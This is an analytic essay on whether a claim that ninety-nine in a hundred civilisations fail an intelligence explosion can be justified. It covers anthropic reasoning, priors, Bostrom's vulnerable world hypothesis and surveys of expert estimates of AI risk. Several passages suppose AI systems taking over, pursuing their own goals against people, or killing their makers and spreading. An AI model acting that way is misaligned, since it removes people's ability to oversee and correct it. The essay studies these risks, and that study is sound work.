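Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion by reasoning from the fact that we exist. It uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that you should consider a possible world more likely if it contains more observers in your situation.

Suppose two possible universes at first seem equally likely. In one, life is rare, and a single civilisation reaches our stage. In the other, a million civilisations reach our stage and none gets any further. Both would look silent to us. But the second contains a million times as many civilisations like ours, so under SIA it becomes a million times as likely as the first, and we should expect to fail. This reasoning makes every universe in which life is rare much less likely, so it directly conflicts with the result of Sandberg and colleagues.

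The main rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, treats you as a random member of some group of observers, and people disagree about which group to use. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains that this principle favours worlds in which people you might be make up a larger share of everyone. A civilisation that spread through space would have far more members after its expansion than before. If such civilisations were common, it would be surprising to find yourself at our early stage, so this principle also favours a filter ahead. According to a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, Grace's thesis found that a third principle does too.

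*SIA won't doom you* objects that the argument ignores time, even though we know roughly how old the galaxy is. A million civilisations might all have reached our stage recently, in which case none would have had time to spread and we could infer little about their future from their silence. But if a million exist now, many probably existed a few tens of millions of years ago too, and some of those could have crossed the galaxy by now. The objection works only if something made civilisations appear at nearly the same time.

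*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a different problem. A civilisation that survived and spread might run enormous numbers of simulations containing people with experiences like ours. SIA would then favour worlds with such simulations even more strongly than worlds with a million doomed planets, and worlds with such simulations contain at least one civilisation that got past the filter. People who find this conclusion absurd have a reason to doubt SIA itself. Another reason is that SIA lets someone become almost certain that the universe is full of life without making any astronomical observations.

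Even if Grace is right, her argument is not evidence that AI is the filter. It makes it more likely that many civilisations reach our stage and then disappear without a trace. An AI that killed its makers and spread would leave a very large trace, so the argument should lower the probability of that disaster and raise the probability of quieter ones, such as a nuclear war that leaves neither people nor machines.

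## What would a claim like "ninety-nine in a hundred fail" rest on?

The claim that ninety-nine in a hundred fail means that of every hundred civilisations that start an intelligence explosion, about ninety-nine do not survive it. We cannot infer that figure from the lack of any sign of other civilisations, because if few exist, that lack is consistent with almost any failure rate. To check the figure, somebody would have to count the civilisations that started an intelligence explosion and those that survived it, and would first have to decide what surviving means. If people live comfortably under machines that they can no longer overrule, one observer might count their civilisation as a survivor and another might count it as a failure.

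The figure has no clear origin, either in fiction or in essays. Centauri Dreams (2013), a blog about interstellar travel, mentions a similar, well-known figure in a post on Bostrom's ideas: 99% of all species that ever lived on Earth are extinct. But that percentage mostly reflects how much time has passed. If species last five million years on average and the number alive at any time stays the same, about 99% of all species will be extinct after 500 million years, even without a catastrophe. The percentage doesn't measure a species' chance of surviving any particular event.

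### Nothing to count

People usually get a frequency from a reference class, a group of similar cases whose outcomes they already know. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance that a house will burn down from the record of similar houses. There is no such group for intelligence explosions, because nobody has observed another civilisation and the outcome for our own is not yet known. Christiano likewise knows of no quantitative model or reference class that would show whether an AI takeover has a 10% or a 50% chance, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

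People can estimate the failure rate from a similar class of cases, but the estimate depends on which class they choose. Nearly all species eventually die out. No technology that people feared would end the world has done so far. Weaker societies have often fared badly after meeting technologically stronger ones. Each class resembles an intelligence explosion in one respect and differs from it in others, and no rule determines which resemblance should count.

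An essay on the science website Edge tries to do without a class of other civilisations by assuming that we are typical observers. If humans, or thinking machines that replaced them, lasted for many millions of years, we would be among the first observers on Earth, and so highly atypical. The essay infers that we will probably die out within a million years. Even if this is right, it doesn't support the claim about AI, as the essay points out, because it doesn't identify what would cause the extinction. The argument also counts equally against a long-lived machine civilisation and a long human future.

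### What follows from knowing nothing

Someone with no data can still assign a probability to each possible failure rate, which statisticians call a prior. The simplest choice, a uniform prior, treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The expected rate is then 50%, and the probability of a rate of 99% or more is 1%, because rates that high make up a hundredth of the range.

Whether this counts against the claim depends entirely on the prior. The four priors in the table are all symmetrical and have the same expected rate, but they assign widely different probabilities to the claim.

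| Prior | Expected failure rate | Chance that at least 99% fail |
|---|---|---|
| Every rate is equally likely | 50% | 1% |
| Rates near 0% and 100% are somewhat more likely (Jeffreys prior, a standard choice in statistics) | 50% | 6% |
| Every tenfold step in the odds is equally likely, from a million to one against failure to a million to one in favour | 50% | 33% |
| Either all civilisations fail or none does, with equal probability | 50% | 50% |

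The third prior suits someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the survival rate, and so finds "one in a thousand survives" about as plausible as "one in a hundred survives". The fourth suits someone who believes control is either impossible in principle or fairly easy once people know how. Neither person has more data than someone with a uniform prior.

The result also depends on how you divide up the problem. Suppose a civilisation has to get past five independent hurdles to survive, and you treat every pass rate as equally likely for each hurdle. On average, half get past each one, so the expected share that gets past all five is 1 in 32, which makes the expected failure rate 97%. There is a 51% chance that the failure rate is 99% or more. But if a civilisation fails only when five independent things all go wrong, as the five premises of the uncontrollability argument might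 suggest, then treating every probability as equally likely for each of them gives an expected failure rate of 3%.

If anyone had observations, they would soon matter more than the prior. With a uniform prior, you would have to see 68 randomly chosen civilisations fail in a row before a failure rate of 99% or more became more likely than not, and about 300 before you could be 95% sure of it. But seeing just one randomly chosen civilisation survive would reduce the chance of such a high rate to less than one in a thousand under any of the four priors in the table. Humanity's survival might therefore be strong evidence against the claim, but only if survivors can count their own survival as an observation.

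### The anthropic shadow

People can look back only on histories that someone survived. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that this leads people to underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that would leave no observers. The "shadow" in the title is the set of histories that nobody could have lived to see.

In the main example used by Ćirković and his co-authors, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and life has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 100 such planets, 50 would have no eruption in a given period, five would have an eruption that life survives, and 45 would lose all life. Only five of the 55 planets that still had observers would have had an eruption, so the survivors' records would show a rate of one in 11, when the true rate is one in two. If every eruption were fatal, the survivors' records would never show any,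 however often they happened. Ćirković and his co-authors conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out half the evidence. Survivors on a dangerous planet do underestimate the danger, but dangerous planets have very few survivors. Suppose 10,000 planets have an eruption rate of one in two per period and another 10,000 have a rate of one in 11, with eruptions equally deadly on both. After 11 periods, only about five of the dangerous planets have survivors whose records show exactly one eruption, compared with 386 of the safer ones. An observer with that record should therefore put the odds of being on a safer planet, where the recorded frequency matches the true one, at about 72 to 1. In a long record the two effects cancel out, so the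 observed frequency is a good guide.

To test the intuition, Thomas imagines a Martian who has studied Earth's history. The Martian would still exist if a volcano had killed everyone on Earth, so the anthropic shadow doesn't affect the Martian's evidence. But the Martian and an Earthling know the same facts about Earth, and it is hard to see why they should draw different conclusions about volcanoes. This reply depends on a view about what people may infer from their own existence, which Thomas expects to remain controversial. Supporters and critics of the self-indication assumption disagree about the same question.

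The dispute matters less for an intelligence explosion than it might seem. Volcanoes could have ended life at any time in billions of years, but nobody could have started an intelligence explosion before there were computers. We can therefore learn almost nothing about the danger from our long history, whether or not there is a shadow. If humanity does survive an intelligence explosion, that will be only one trial, and Thomas's result is about long records. With a uniform prior, counting our survival would lower the expected failure rate only from one half to one third, though it would nearly rule out rates of 99% or more.

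The anthropic shadow also can't support the claim that most civilisations fail. Even if Ćirković and his co-authors are right, it follows only that survivors can't infer how great a danger was from having survived it. That removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't evidence that civilisations fail.

A more ordinary selection effect would arise if we met other civilisations. Thomas describes a man who looks for ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned nothing about the diet, because he would have found living centenarians however unhealthy it was. If we met ten civilisations travelling between the stars, we would be in the same position, since those that had died out would not be travelling. To estimate the failure rate, we would also have to find ruins, or observe civilisations before their intelligence explosions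 began and wait to see what happened.

### A careful civilisation among careless ones

Even a reliable frequency would not tell us our own chance of survival, because that chance could depend on how careful we are. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 civilisations are careful, and that half of those survive while the other 980 all fail. Then 990 fail, which is exactly ninety-nine in a hundred, even though a careful civilisation has an even chance of surviving.

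A civilisation that cannot tell whether it is careful or careless should put its chance of survival at 1%. Evidence of care raises that figure, though perhaps by less than people would hope. Suppose that 90% of careful civilisations set up independent inspections of their AI developers, and that 10% of careless ones do the same for show. Then 18 careful and 98 careless civilisations have inspections, and nine of those 116 survive, so having inspections raises a civilisation's chance from 1% to about 8%. It would take several independent signs of this kind to bring the chance close to one half.

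Whether we should copy the careful civilisations depends on why half of them survive. If care itself protects them, becoming more careful would improve our chances. But perhaps they are careful because their circumstances were easier, for instance because only one developer was able to build the technology and it had no rivals. Their habits would then be a result of good luck, and we might copy all those habits and still fail.

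The example also shows that a high failure rate does not imply that an intelligence explosion is uncontrollable by nature. Ninety-nine in a hundred could fail even if a method of control worked half the time, because hardly anyone used it. If control were impossible in principle, being careful would not help any group.

### A mechanism instead of a sample

A known mechanism can justify a claim of a high failure rate without a count of past failures. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse under a certain load even if nobody has built one like it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes a mechanism that might support such a claim about technology. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys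 the civilisation that invents it.

His main thought experiment is about nuclear weapons. They need rare materials and large factories, so only states can make them. If physics had allowed anyone to release the same energy with some glass, some metal and a source of electricity, a few angry people could have destroyed one city after another, and a government could hardly have banned the ingredients. Before physicists did the research, nobody knew how hard it would be to make such weapons.

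The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation first leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing serious harm, the world can't reliably solve problems that require all states to cooperate, and people's motives vary so much that some would use almost any weapon.

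If each major invention had an independent 1% chance of being a black ball, 99% of civilisations would draw one within about 460 inventions. But the 1% is made up, and nobody knows what share of inventions are black balls. The calculation also covers every technology, while the claim is only about intelligence explosions. A civilisation destroyed by an engineered virus before it built advanced AI wouldn't count towards the claim.

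Bostrom's hypothesis leads to the claim about intelligence explosions only if we also assume that AI able to start one is a black ball, and that nearly all civilisations are still in the default condition when they build it. The uncontrollability argument is in effect an argument for the first of these assumptions. Some of its premises would hold for other civilisations if they hold for ours, because mathematics and physics are the same everywhere. For example, a proof about what one program can determine about another applies to any civilisation that uses computers.

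The premise that rivals will not hold back is harder to extend to other civilisations, because the evidence for it comes from companies and states on one planet. Natural selection may produce competitive creatures wherever it operates, which would make races common. But some civilisations might have had a single government for thousands of years before they invented the computer. Nobody knows what proportion would be like that, and the failure rate depends heavily on it, so we can't use the vulnerable world hypothesis to estimate how many civilisations fail. The hypothesis does identify something a civilisation could change, which is its political system.

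### Estimates for humanity

Many people have put a number on humanity's own chances. Useful sources include Christiano's lectures, Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and two collections of estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, including Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic. The newest survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts dates from December 2024 but came out only in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The numbers are hard to compare because they are about different events under different conditions.

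| Source | Estimate | Event | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | "Something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | Developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Near certainty | Everyone dies | Somebody builds superintelligence with something like present techniques |
| LeCun, as listed in *The AI Risk Spectrum* | Below 0.01% | "Doom", which people define differently | Not given |
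| AI Impacts survey, as reported by Portfolio | Median 10%, mean 18.3% | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None, so it includes the chance that people slow down or never build such AI |

Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as helpless as you would be against the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his coin-flip estimate is for takeover, not extinction. He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect people to take the fastest path. But he calls the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

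Yudkowsky and Soares's near certainty is also conditional. Aaron Scher, their colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the condition explicitly in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), saying that superintelligence would go catastrophically wrong if humanity built it "with our current methods and our current understanding". Someone who is 98% confident of this, and who thinks there is an even chance that a treaty will prevent superintelligence from being built that way, should put the risk of such a catastrophe at 49%. That is almost the same as Christiano's coin flip, but this person is much more pessimistic than Christiano about the technology and much more hopeful about politics.

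Low numbers are equally ambiguous. A survey respondent might answer 10% because they think superhuman AI will almost certainly arrive but is fairly safe, or because they think it would almost certainly kill us but will probably never arrive. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, commenters on Hanania add that some optimists must be assuming that governments will ban or restrict the technology. These optimists' estimates are low partly because they expect regulation, so it would be a mistake to cite those estimates as a reason not to regulate.

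The conditions attached to a number also tend to change when people repeat it. On TVW, Scher described the survey's median as about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers' answers also covered disempowerment without extinction, and the question didn't ask them to assume that development continues.

### How much weight can the surveys bear?

AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in the 2023 survey. But the median doesn't show how much the respondents disagreed. The middle half of their answers ranged from 1% to 25%, according to a chart that Hanania discusses.

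The researchers' answers can also depend heavily on wording. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when they were asked when every occupation could be automated, the date for a 50% chance was 2098. The organisers cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. Wording seems to matter less for questions about catastrophe. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

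Who answers the question makes at least as much difference. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how people at a Harvard event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the event began, their median answer was about 50%, ten times the researchers' median. They had chosen to attend, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did.

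The same caution applies to insiders. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also says at least 10%, which he calls "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50%. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Nanda and Irving as part of a series. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade calls the sample unrepresentative. It approached people through its own contacts, and those with something to say were most likely to agree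 to an interview.

Some experts decline to give a number. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050, and some said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%, while others said the risk was low and the evidence very weak.

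When O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main worry, only 3% named existential risk. This doesn't contradict the AI Impacts survey, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and asked specifically about an intelligence explosion. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics were more sceptical.

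Both groups had reasons to lean the way they did. Interviewees said that believers tend to leave universities for companies, which have investors to impress. One said that anyone who raises the subject in a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The 25 were also not a random sample, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose them partly for the variety of their views. That twenty of the 25 named a serious risk doesn't imply an 80% chance of disaster, because they weren't estimating its probability. And 16 of the transcripts contain doubts that growth would be explosive at all.
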